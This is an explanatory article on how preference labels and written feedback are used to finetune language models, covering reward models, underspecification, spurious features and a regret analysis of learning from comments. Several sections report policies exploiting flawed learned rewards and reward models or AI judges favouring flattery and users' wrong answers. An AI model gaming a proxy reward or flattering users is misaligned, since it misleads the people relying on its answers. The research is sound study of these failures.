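# Natural-language feedback and pairwise preference labels for finetuning language models

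## What are preference labels and natural-language feedback?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then finetune them, which means training them further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset so that they answer the way people want. Much of that data consists of judgments about the model's own answers. An evaluator usually gives a preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt is better but not why. An evaluator can also give natural-language feedback, or written feedback, which explains in ordinary language what is wrong with an answer or why one answer is better than another.

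Preference labels are far more common than written feedback. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists written feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail. According to Lambert, written feedback offers a richer learning signal but is more complicated to collect.

### From preference labels to a changed model

After its first training, a language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may carry on with a question about Germany. Developers therefore begin with supervised finetuning. People write good answers, called demonstrations, to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers word by word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of the procedure,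 which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. Supervised finetuning produces a starting policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons for 33,000 prompts by asking a labeler to rank between four and nine answers to each one, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so it may still be incorrect. Evaluators also disagree with each other. The InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so any training method that uses their choices has to treat them as noisy.

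Labels exist only for answers that somebody has read, whereas the next stage needs a verdict on every new answer the policy writes. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the scalar reward. The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to people's choices. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of an evaluator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

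$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

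To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model already scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and training on the pair changes the model little. If it scores the chosen answer two points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is much larger.

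The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for human judgment, however, and a policy that pursues it without restraint will drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

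$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It averages, over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small one gives it more freedom to increase reward. In 2022, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, trained with this procedure, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

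*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model from this procedure. It uses a mathematical correspondence between policies and reward functions to train the policy directly on preference pairs, with a cross-entropy loss instead of reinforcement learning.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and they increasingly use other models to produce the preference labels. Some reward models write a critique before they output a judgment. According to Lambert, it is not known how the leading laboratories balance human and machine labels.

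### Kinds of written feedback

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of this pipeline, people read posts from the website Reddit and picked the better of two summaries. Suppose that one such post comes from a woman who has left her job after six years, because her employer moved her to permanent night shifts, and who wonders what to tell future employers. Two summaries are on offer:

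- Summary A: "I quit my job of six years because my employer moved me to permanent night shifts and would not discuss going back to days. I have nothing else lined up, and I don't know how to explain my leaving in interviews."
- Summary B: "Quit my job after six years with nothing lined up. How do I explain it in interviews?"

A is long and gives the reason for leaving, while B is short and omits it. Someone who prefers A, or who thinks B is inadequate, could express this in several ways.

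| Form of feedback | What the person supplies |
|---|---|
| Preference label | A is better than B. |
| Numerical rating | B gets 4 out of 7. |
| Critique that only evaluates | "B leaves out why she quit." |
| Critique that prescribes a fix | "Add that she quit because of the move to night shifts." |
| Rationale for the label | "A is better because it gives her reason for leaving, and her question turns on that." |
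| User's follow-up message | "But why did she leave?" |
| Edit | B, with "over a forced move to night shifts" inserted after "six years" |
| Demonstration | "Quit after six years when my employer put me on permanent nights. What do I say in interviews?" |

A critique concerns a single answer. If it only evaluates the answer, the learner has to work out how to fix it. That is easy here, since the reason is in the post, but harder when the complaint is that the tone is wrong. If the critique prescribes a fix, the learner has fewer options but still has to choose the wording. A rationale explains a comparison between two answers, so it may praise A without mentioning a fixable fault in B. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between explanations of why a labeled output is correct and feedback on how to improve a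 candidate output.

The follow-up message differs from the others because the user wants to know why the woman left and is not trying to evaluate anything. Anyone who trains on the message must infer that the summary was at fault, and that inference can be wrong because people also ask further questions about good summaries.

A numerical rating, like a critique, judges one answer. It shows how good that answer is, which a bare preference label does not, but it gives no reason, and people use scales inconsistently. According to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), relative judgments come naturally to people and are easier to collect than absolute ones, but they carry less information.

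Unlike most written comments, edits and demonstrations contain text that the model can imitate directly. A method that learns from comments therefore needs a way to turn them into better answers or a training signal. An edit also shows where B fails, without explaining why the change is an improvement. A demonstration need not refer to B at all. The terminology is not settled. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) calls edits and demonstrations "prescriptive" and comments "descriptive", so both kinds of critique in the table would count as descriptive.

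*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback that improves one answer while the model is running, without changing its parameters, from feedback that changes the parameters and so affects all later answers. Only the second kind is finetuning, and even it can discard much of the text. In one of the paper's examples, a judgment that one response is better than another, together with its reason, becomes a preference pair. Converting the rationale for choosing A in the table this way would leave only the label in the first row.

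### Early history

Programs learned from human advice long before they could process it in plain language. Jiang and colleagues trace this work to the 1990s, when people wrote advice for one learning agent in a programming language. Numerical rewards from human users followed in the 2000s. Comparisons came later, and they are easier for people to give but harder for machines to use.

Work on dialogue systems introduced feedback in ordinary language. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) trained a small neural network on conversations in which a learner answered questions about films or very short stories ("Mary travelled to the kitchen. Where is Mary?") and a teacher replied. In some of the ten versions of the task, the teacher only said whether the answer was right or wrong, while in others the teacher gave the correct answer, a hint such as "No, they are downstairs", or a reason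 such as "No, because John moved to the bathroom".

That paper's new method, forward prediction, trained the network to predict the teacher's reply. To predict whether the teacher will say "yes, that's right", a network needs some idea of the right answer, so learning to predict replies also improves its answers. In one version, the network received the teacher's words but no numerical reward. Forward prediction still reached 98% to 100% accuracy on the stories, even when only 1% of the learner's recorded answers were right. The rival method, imitating rewarded answers, stayed below 30% because it had no rewarded answers to imitate.

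The content of the reply mattered too. On the film questions, with half the recorded answers correct, forward prediction scored 48% when learning from plain yes-or-no replies, 58% from hints and 60% from corrections. It scored only 43% from reasons in that setting, but reasons worked better than yes-or-no replies when most of the recorded answers were wrong. The replies were all scripted, with six templates for positive replies and six for negative ones. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) then used replies from real people, recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and let the system learn during the conversation.

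Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that asked users for feedback. When a classifier estimated from the user's messages that the conversation was not going well, the bot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" It then trained to predict the users' answers. These answers were mostly demonstrations of a better reply. In a sample of 200, 53% were lines the bot could have used word for word, about a quarter contained a suggested line, and the rest gave instructions or several options.

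The feedback helped most when other data were scarce. A bot trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation picked the right reply out of 20 30.3% of the time, and adding 60,000 feedback examples raised this to 37.8%. When the bot was trained on all 131,000 conversation examples, adding the same feedback raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Hancock and colleagues also found that 20,000 feedback examples helped about as much as 60,000 examples from conversations in which the user had seemed satisfied. They attributed this to each piece of feedback addressing a mistake.

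These systems chose their answers from a list of candidates. By 2022, large language models could write their own answers and follow instructions about how to change them, and Scheurer and colleagues proposed finetuning such models on written feedback. They argued that each comparison in a set of preference labels carries little information about what people want. They wrote comments on 100 model-written summaries of Reddit posts, had a model rewrite each summary to fit its comment, and finetuned GPT-3 on the rewritten versions. Evaluators preferred the finetuned model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, with a standard error of five points. The test covered only 100 posts, and Scheurer and colleagues called the findings initial.

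## What does a pairwise label fail to tell the learner?

A preference label selects one of two answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. Evaluators' mistakes lower that amount, and how often evaluators agree with each other gives an estimate of the reduction.

Suppose that two evaluators agree on 70% of pairs. Assume that every pair has a correct choice, equally likely to be either answer, and that each evaluator finds it with the same probability $p$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

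$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.7, \qquad p \approx 0.816$$

Each evaluator is therefore right about 81.6% of the time. The information in a label about the correct choice is one bit minus the uncertainty that remains once the learner has seen the label:

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.31 \text{ bit}$$

The same formula gives about 0.36 bit for the InstructGPT labelers, who agreed 73% of the time. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports 62.7% agreement, or roughly 0.2 bit. The formula fits this figure only loosely, because the study compared one annotator with the majority vote of three others and gave half credit when only one side called a tie.

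These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that evaluators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all evaluators get the same 40% of pairs right because those pairs are easy, and guess on the rest. They still agree 70% of the time, but each is now right only 70% of the time, and a label carries about 0.12 bit for a learner that cannot tell easy pairs from hard ones. Shared biases also inflate agreement, since two evaluators who both like long answers will often make the same mistake.

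Rankings add less information than the number of pairs suggests. A labeler who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairs, but nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so the whole ranking carries at most 18.5 bits rather than 36.

Annotators' preferences also depend on how they are asked. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to rate answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to compare the same answers in pairs. The ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of cases for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, counting a tie on only one side as a disagreement. In some cases, annotators rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two. A pairwise label does not record which of these qualities determined the choice.

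### Two goals that fit the same labels

In the example from the previous section, Summary A is long and gives the woman's reason for leaving her job, while Summary B is short and omits it. Suppose that a reward model scores summaries on these two features alone:

$$r(y) = w_{\text{reason}}\, g(y) + w_{\text{long}}\, l(y)$$

Here $g(y)$ is 1 if the summary gives the reason and 0 if it does not, and $l(y)$ is 1 if the summary is long and 0 if it is short. Summary A scores $w_{\text{reason}} + w_{\text{long}}$ and Summary B scores zero, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts

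$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(w_{\text{reason}} + w_{\text{long}})$$

If the two features occur together in every training pair, only the sum of the weights affects the loss. Any weights that add up to 3 predict the label with probability 0.95. They can disagree completely about other pairs, such as this one:

- Summary C: "Quit after six years over a forced move to night shifts. How do I explain it in interviews?"
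- Summary D: "I recently left the job that I had held for the past six years. I don't have anything else lined up at the moment, and I keep wondering how I should explain my departure when employers ask me about it in interviews."

C is short and gives the reason, while D is long and omits it. The probability of preferring C is therefore $\sigma(w_{\text{reason}} - w_{\text{long}})$.

| Weights (reason, long) | Probability of A over B | Probability of C over D |
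|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| (0, 3) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This is underspecification, meaning that the training data fit several different goals equally well. A million more pairs like A and B would not change that. The training procedure still has to return some set of weights, and its design determines which. For example, a standard penalty on large weights would produce (1.5, 1.5), which scores C and D equally, although nobody thinks they are equally good. A written rationale could rule out the length explanation directly, whereas trying to infer the evaluator's reason from the labels afterwards would leave the same ambiguity.

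Real datasets usually contain some pairs in which the features don't vary together. If these make up 1% of 10,000 pairs, only 100 labels provide information about the difference between the weights, and labeling mistakes have a large effect in so small a sample. More labels from the same source may not fix this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data leave the reward underdetermined whatever the sample size.

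*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific result for Direct Preference Optimization with log-linear policies, in which each feature of an answer adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of its probability. Such a policy can keep relying on an irrelevant feature even with unlimited data. This happens if winning answers have more of the feature, or if the feature varies together with a relevant one and takes over part of its weight. Both are properties of the source of the pairs, so more pairs from that source don't remove them.

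### Accurate predictions and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of the problem, using simulated robots. A program with access to the true reward compared recorded attempts at each task, so the labels in the main experiment contained no human error. Comparing every pair of 324 attempts gave 52,326 labels per task. The team trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a policy to maximise the reward model's score.

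| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success rate of its policy | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm's tip to a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Bring food to a person's mouth | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, a reward model can predict the labels accurately and still reward the wrong behaviour. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recorded attempts, so the signed distance between them predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so a robot that minimises it carries the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate slightly with success, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun.

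Tien and colleagues checked that poor reinforcement learning had not caused the robot's spinning. The learned reward was 45 for the spinning robot and 3.4 for a competent one, so the policy had succeeded at optimizing it.

More data helped on some tasks but not others. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 labels to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but success at scratching stayed between 0% and 1%. In a simpler running task, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. Larger reward models did not reliably help. Adding random errors to the labels made the policies much worse, even though the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high.

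These were small networks that took physical measurements as input, so we can infer little about chatbots from the success rates. But the experiment does show that accuracy on held-out labels is weak evidence that the learned goal is correct. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same coincidences, while training moves the policy away from that source and toward whatever scores higher.

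### Length, formatting and flattery

Similar errors turn up in reward models for language. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of the feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people compared each pair of answers, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference. The team then ran the pairs through four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

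The models favoured the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so this figure is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all five features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

The reward models chose the flattering version no more often than people did. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human labels with such judges could therefore add a bias toward flattery that their human evaluators do not have.

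Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the origin of these habits in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer had list formatting, evaluators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. A small bias in the labels seems to have become a larger one in the reward model. This fits the two-weights account, although comparing correlations cannot prove where the bias came from.

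Newer reward models still have these problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a public ranking at the time. To test for flattery, they kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer also lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

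To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length and a correct one more than twice as long. An older reward model performed at chance when the lengths were similar but did well when the correct solution was much longer. Several newer models instead penalised long correct solutions, because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had overcorrected.

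### What better comparisons can fix

Many of these faults come from the choice of pairs and the number of evaluators, both of which developers can change. Having several evaluators label each pair and taking the majority vote reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the evaluators share. If evaluators are independent and each is right 81.6% of the time, a majority of three is right 91% of the time and a majority of five 95%.

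Labelling pairs in which the features favour different summaries directly addresses underspecification. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single label on summaries C and D favours one of the extreme weightings, (3, 0) or (0, 3), over the other by about 20 to 1, whereas no number of labels on pairs like A and B can distinguish the two. Pairs like C and D are hard to find because either somebody has to suspect in advance that length influences the labels, or an algorithm has to search for pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree.

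Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested an algorithmic approach in six small grid worlds. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves, so when an attempt goes straight to the goal and stops, still water coincides with success. Their method picks the recorded attempt whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. It sorts the chosen attempts into a single order, and evaluators can declare ties. In a task with lava to avoid, the resulting policies earned an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning.

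The method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but Chen and colleagues ran each only five times and did not consider the statistical evidence very strong. Two other methods of active selection often did no better than ordinary preference learning. The experiments used labels with little noise. Because the algorithm selects from existing attempts, it cannot separate two features that always occur together in those attempts.

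Developers can also write the missing pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote the rejected answers in training pairs to contain more of an unwanted feature, then trained the reward models further on the results. Disagreement between the models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, where the original models had not favoured the feature more than people did. The added pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, which probably taught the models to penalize it rather than ignore it.

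An evaluator can use a tie to show that a feature should make no difference. If an evaluator calls a long and a short summary equally good, and both give the woman's reason, then under the Bradley-Terry model $\sigma(w_{\text{long}}) = 0.5$, so $w_{\text{long}}$ must be zero. Pairs like A and B still require the weights to add up to 3, so the two kinds of data together give (3, 0), the intended goal.

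Many datasets lose this information. Bansal and colleagues let annotators answer "equal" but removed those answers before training because the standard loss does not use them. Moya and colleagues keep ties by choosing the winner at random with equal probability. The effect of a tie on the model grows with the difference between the model's current scores for the two answers, up to a limit, and is zero if the scores are equal. By selecting the ties with the largest predicted effect, they needed fewer ties than random selection did to reduce reliance on irrelevant features by about the same amount. But constructing the ties requires knowing which feature is irrelevant, and the original labels do not provide that knowledge.

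Correcting one feature of a model's answers can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model using a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels.

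Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved. To tell the difference, developers have to examine the newly trained policy's answers and track several features at once. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with that evidence.

### Undecided evaluators and preferences about a whole rule

All these remedies assume that an evaluator has a view on each pair and that these views together show what the evaluator wants. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question both assumptions. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities that can conflict.

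When an undecided person has to choose between two options, the resulting label looks the same as a confident judgment. The person may be indifferent because nothing important is at stake, as most people would be if asked whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Or they may be in conflict because there are strong reasons on each side, as when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people who had compared candidates for a kidney transplant and found signs of indecision in 18 of them.

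They then simulated the effect on learning. In each simulated decision, a person with five priorities compared two of five candidates. The learner chose the questions it expected to be most informative and estimated the weight of each priority. When undecided but forced to choose, some people tossed a coin, while others followed their top priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these weights were nearly as good as possible on average, but the worst single decision lost 17% to 39% of the benefit at stake.

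Letting people report indecision made the learner's estimates of their weights much more accurate. Flanigan and Si measured error as the sum of the differences between true and estimated weights, which cannot exceed 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014 with a moderate amount of indecision, 0.16 with forced choices, and 0.34 when undecided answers were discarded. Forced choices produced the larger error even though they followed exactly the pattern of noise that the learner assumed. An undecided answer is informative because it often means that the considerations on the two sides nearly balance, which rules out most combinations of weights. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no further difference.

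The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real evaluators might report indecision to avoid effort. They also expect smaller gains when the learner does not choose its questions. Even in the simulation, forced choices did better when indecision was most extreme.

Comparisons between two options for a single decision cannot reveal some priorities, because those priorities concern a whole decision rule. Suppose a rule must allocate two identical goods, one at a time, between two people, one of whom is the evaluator's relative. The evaluator mainly wants each person to get one good, with weight 0.9, and slightly wants to favour the relative, with weight 0.1. The evaluator is then asked who should get the first good. An equal split requires giving it to the relative if the other person will get the second, and to the other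 person if the relative will. These two possibilities cancel, so the answer reflects only the wish to favour the relative.

With unlimited labels, a standard learner would conclude that the relative should get both goods. By the evaluator's weights, that rule scores 0.10, while an equal split scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that, in cases like this, someone who has the priority and someone who lacks it give answers that differ statistically only in their overall level of noise. The proof assumes that respondents treat all possible decisions elsewhere alike.

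Less extreme cases distort the labels. An evaluator who wants one person to receive 55% of the goods will tend to choose that person in every comparison, so the learner will give that person everything.

Flanigan and Si work mostly with simple allocation problems, but the argument also applies to language models. A person may want a model to summarise comparable posts by men and women in the same way, and they cannot express that by comparing two summaries of one post. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities, in text or through structured questions, and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. They have not yet fully worked out this method. It would still miss the weight of a priority like the equal split, because estimating that weight requires questions about more than one decision at a time.

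## Does a written comment tell the learner more?

A preference label carries at most one bit of information, and a comment can carry more. But much of the information in a long comment may be useless to the learner, so counting bits does not show how much the comment helps. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how many attempts a learner needs to find good answers, and compares learning from comments with learning from numerical rewards.

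### Learning when the reward is hidden

In their setting, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as an answer to a question. Each action $a$ has a reward $r^*(a)$ between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. It sees only text about the action. Regret is the total reward that the learner loses over $T$ attempts by not choosing the best action every time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big( \max_a r^*(a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(A_t)\big] \Big)$$

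Here $A_t$ is the action at attempt $t$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

The learner begins with a set of hypotheses $\mathcal{H}$. Each hypothesis $\eta$ is a description, in words or code, that determines the reward and the feedback that every action would receive. For the summaries in the previous section, one hypothesis might be that the evaluator wants the summary to include the woman's reason for leaving, and another that the evaluator wants a long summary.

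A hypothesis verifier then checks hypotheses against comments. This function, $\ell(a,o,\eta)$, is 0 if hypothesis $\eta$ is consistent with comment $o$ on action $a$, and positive, up to 1, if they conflict. A hypothesis can be consistent with a comment and still be false. A label preferring Summary A to Summary B is consistent with both hypotheses about the evaluator, but the comment "B leaves out why she quit" conflicts with the one about length.

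Xu and colleagues give the example of a learner who guesses coin tosses and knows that the chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If it guesses heads and the feedback is "miss", all three probabilities remain possible. If the feedback also includes a comment that the coin seems to favour tails, a suitable verifier can reject 0.5.

### The transfer eluder dimension

Suppose the learner has tried several actions and understood every comment. If the hypotheses that remain consistent with those comments all assign about the same reward to the next action, the learner already knows that action's reward. Otherwise, its reward is still uncertain. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after the comments on the earlier actions. If this dimension is small, a few comments are enough to determine the rewards of all actions.

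For the formal version, let $f_{\eta'}(a)$ be the distribution of comments on action $a$ if hypothesis $\eta'$ is true. The excess loss of another hypothesis $\eta$ measures how much worse it fits those comments than the best-fitting hypothesis does:

$$e_{\eta'}(a,\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_{\eta'}(a)}\big[\ell(a,O,\eta)\big] - \min_{\eta''\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_{\eta'}(a)}\big[\ell(a,O,\eta'')\big]$$

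An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if every pair of hypotheses satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_{\eta'}(a_i,\eta) \le \epsilon^2 \;\Longrightarrow\; |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on earlier actions if hypotheses that the comments on those actions do not distinguish must nearly agree about the reward of $a$. Otherwise $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer independent. The dimension $\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H},\ell,\epsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, each is $\epsilon'$-transfer independent of those before it. The ordinary eluder dimension, an older measure for learning from rewards, uses differences in reward for both the earlier actions and $a$.

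One of the paper's examples is a mathematics problem whose solution has $L$ steps, with $K$ possible choices for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table gives the most wrong attempts a careful learner could make when $L = 4$ and $K = 10$.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the transfer eluder dimension | Most wrong attempts, $L=4$, $K=10$ |
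|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right (the reward) | $K^L$ | 9,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $KL$ | 36 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 4 |
| The full correct solution | 1 | 1 |

With the reward alone, the learner has to try whole solutions one after another. If a comment names step 3 as the first mistake, the learner can keep steps 1 and 2 and cross off one choice for step 3. It can cross off at most nine wrong choices at each of the four steps, so it makes at most 36 wrong attempts. In another of the paper's examples, the learner has to find a hidden string of zeros and ones. A string of 20 digits has more than a million possible values, but feedback that marks each digit as right or wrong reveals the answer after one attempt.

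These gaps are so large because the reward is all or nothing. A score that counted the correct steps before the first mistake would carry the same information as a comment naming the first wrong step. Pairwise comparisons could also work well if the evaluator preferred whichever attempt got further before its first mistake and could declare a tie. The learner could then test two choices for a step at once and would need at most 20 comparisons. In this example, feedback saves attempts by locating the error, which comments often do but scores and comparisons can do too.

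Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, comments are never harder to learn from than rewards if the feedback is discriminative. Feedback is discriminative if the verifier can use the comments on an action to distinguish any two hypotheses that assign that action different rewards. Comments that leave out an answer's overall quality may not meet this condition.

### The regret result and its assumptions

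Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm, HELiX, to show that a learner can exploit a small transfer eluder dimension. After each comment, HELiX discards the hypotheses that fit the comments so far clearly worse than the best-fitting one. If some action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it finds the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis assigns to any action, and tries that action. Its regret is at most of the order

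$$\tilde{O}\Big(T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}\Big)$$

where $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The average loss per attempt shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many attempts. Standard algorithms that see the reward achieve $\sqrt{T}$, where halving takes four times as many. HELiX matches that rate if the verifier has a more specific form, such as a squared error.

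The transfer eluder dimension can also overstate the difficulty of learning. If a comment identifies the best action but gives no information about the other rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner already knows what to do. HELiX handles this case because the best action is the same under every remaining hypothesis.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The learner's set of hypotheses must include the true one, and the learner must be able to work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis. The comments must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other. Above all, the verifier must interpret the comments correctly, because the learner sees them only through it. Misreadings that average out do no lasting harm, but systematic ones do. An average verifier error of up to $\Delta$ adds a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$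 per attempt to the bound, so reducing the error 100-fold shrinks this term only tenfold.

Real comments can violate these assumptions. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the documentation for a public feedback dataset, gives an example in which three annotators comment on the same short program. One pointed out that the program inserts the wrong letter when encrypting a word, while another called the code fully correct because the instructions were ambiguous. A learner that treated the second comment as true would discard the first annotator's hypothesis.

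Language models also don't always act on good comments. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models failed to fully incorporate external feedback. The study ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data, but did not find the cause. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.

Xu and colleagues tested a practical version of HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, using a language model to propose hypotheses and score actions. This version earned more reward than the same model when it proposed one hypothesis and acted on it. Both methods received text feedback, so the experiment did not compare comments with rewards. The experiment also left the model's parameters unchanged, so it provides no direct evidence about finetuning.

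### What comments add in HelpSteer3

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* attempts to measure the information in real feedback from HelpSteer3, in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. Each annotator gave a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and a short written reason. The sign of the score serves as the preference label. The survey tests how well each kind of feedback from one annotator predicts $Y$, the majority's preference.

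The estimator compares the uncertainty about $Y$ before and after a simple classifier sees the feedback $X$:

$$\hat{I}(Y;X) = \hat{H}(Y) - \widehat{CE}(Y \mid X)$$

The entropy $\hat{H}(Y)$ is the initial uncertainty, which is one bit if each answer wins half the time. The cross-entropy $\widehat{CE}$ is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome, on data held out from training. A classifier that always gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 would have a cross-entropy of 0.15 bit, so the estimated information would be 0.85 bit. To find what a further signal adds to feedback $Z$ that the classifier already has, the survey subtracts one cross-entropy from another:

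$$\hat{I}(Y;X \mid Z) = \widehat{CE}(Y \mid Z) - \widehat{CE}(Y \mid X,Z)$$

The classifier is a logistic regression. A separate, fixed language model turns each written reason into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. The survey adds the label first, then the score, then the embedding. By this measure, the label captures most of the information about the majority's preference, and the scores and written reasons add little.

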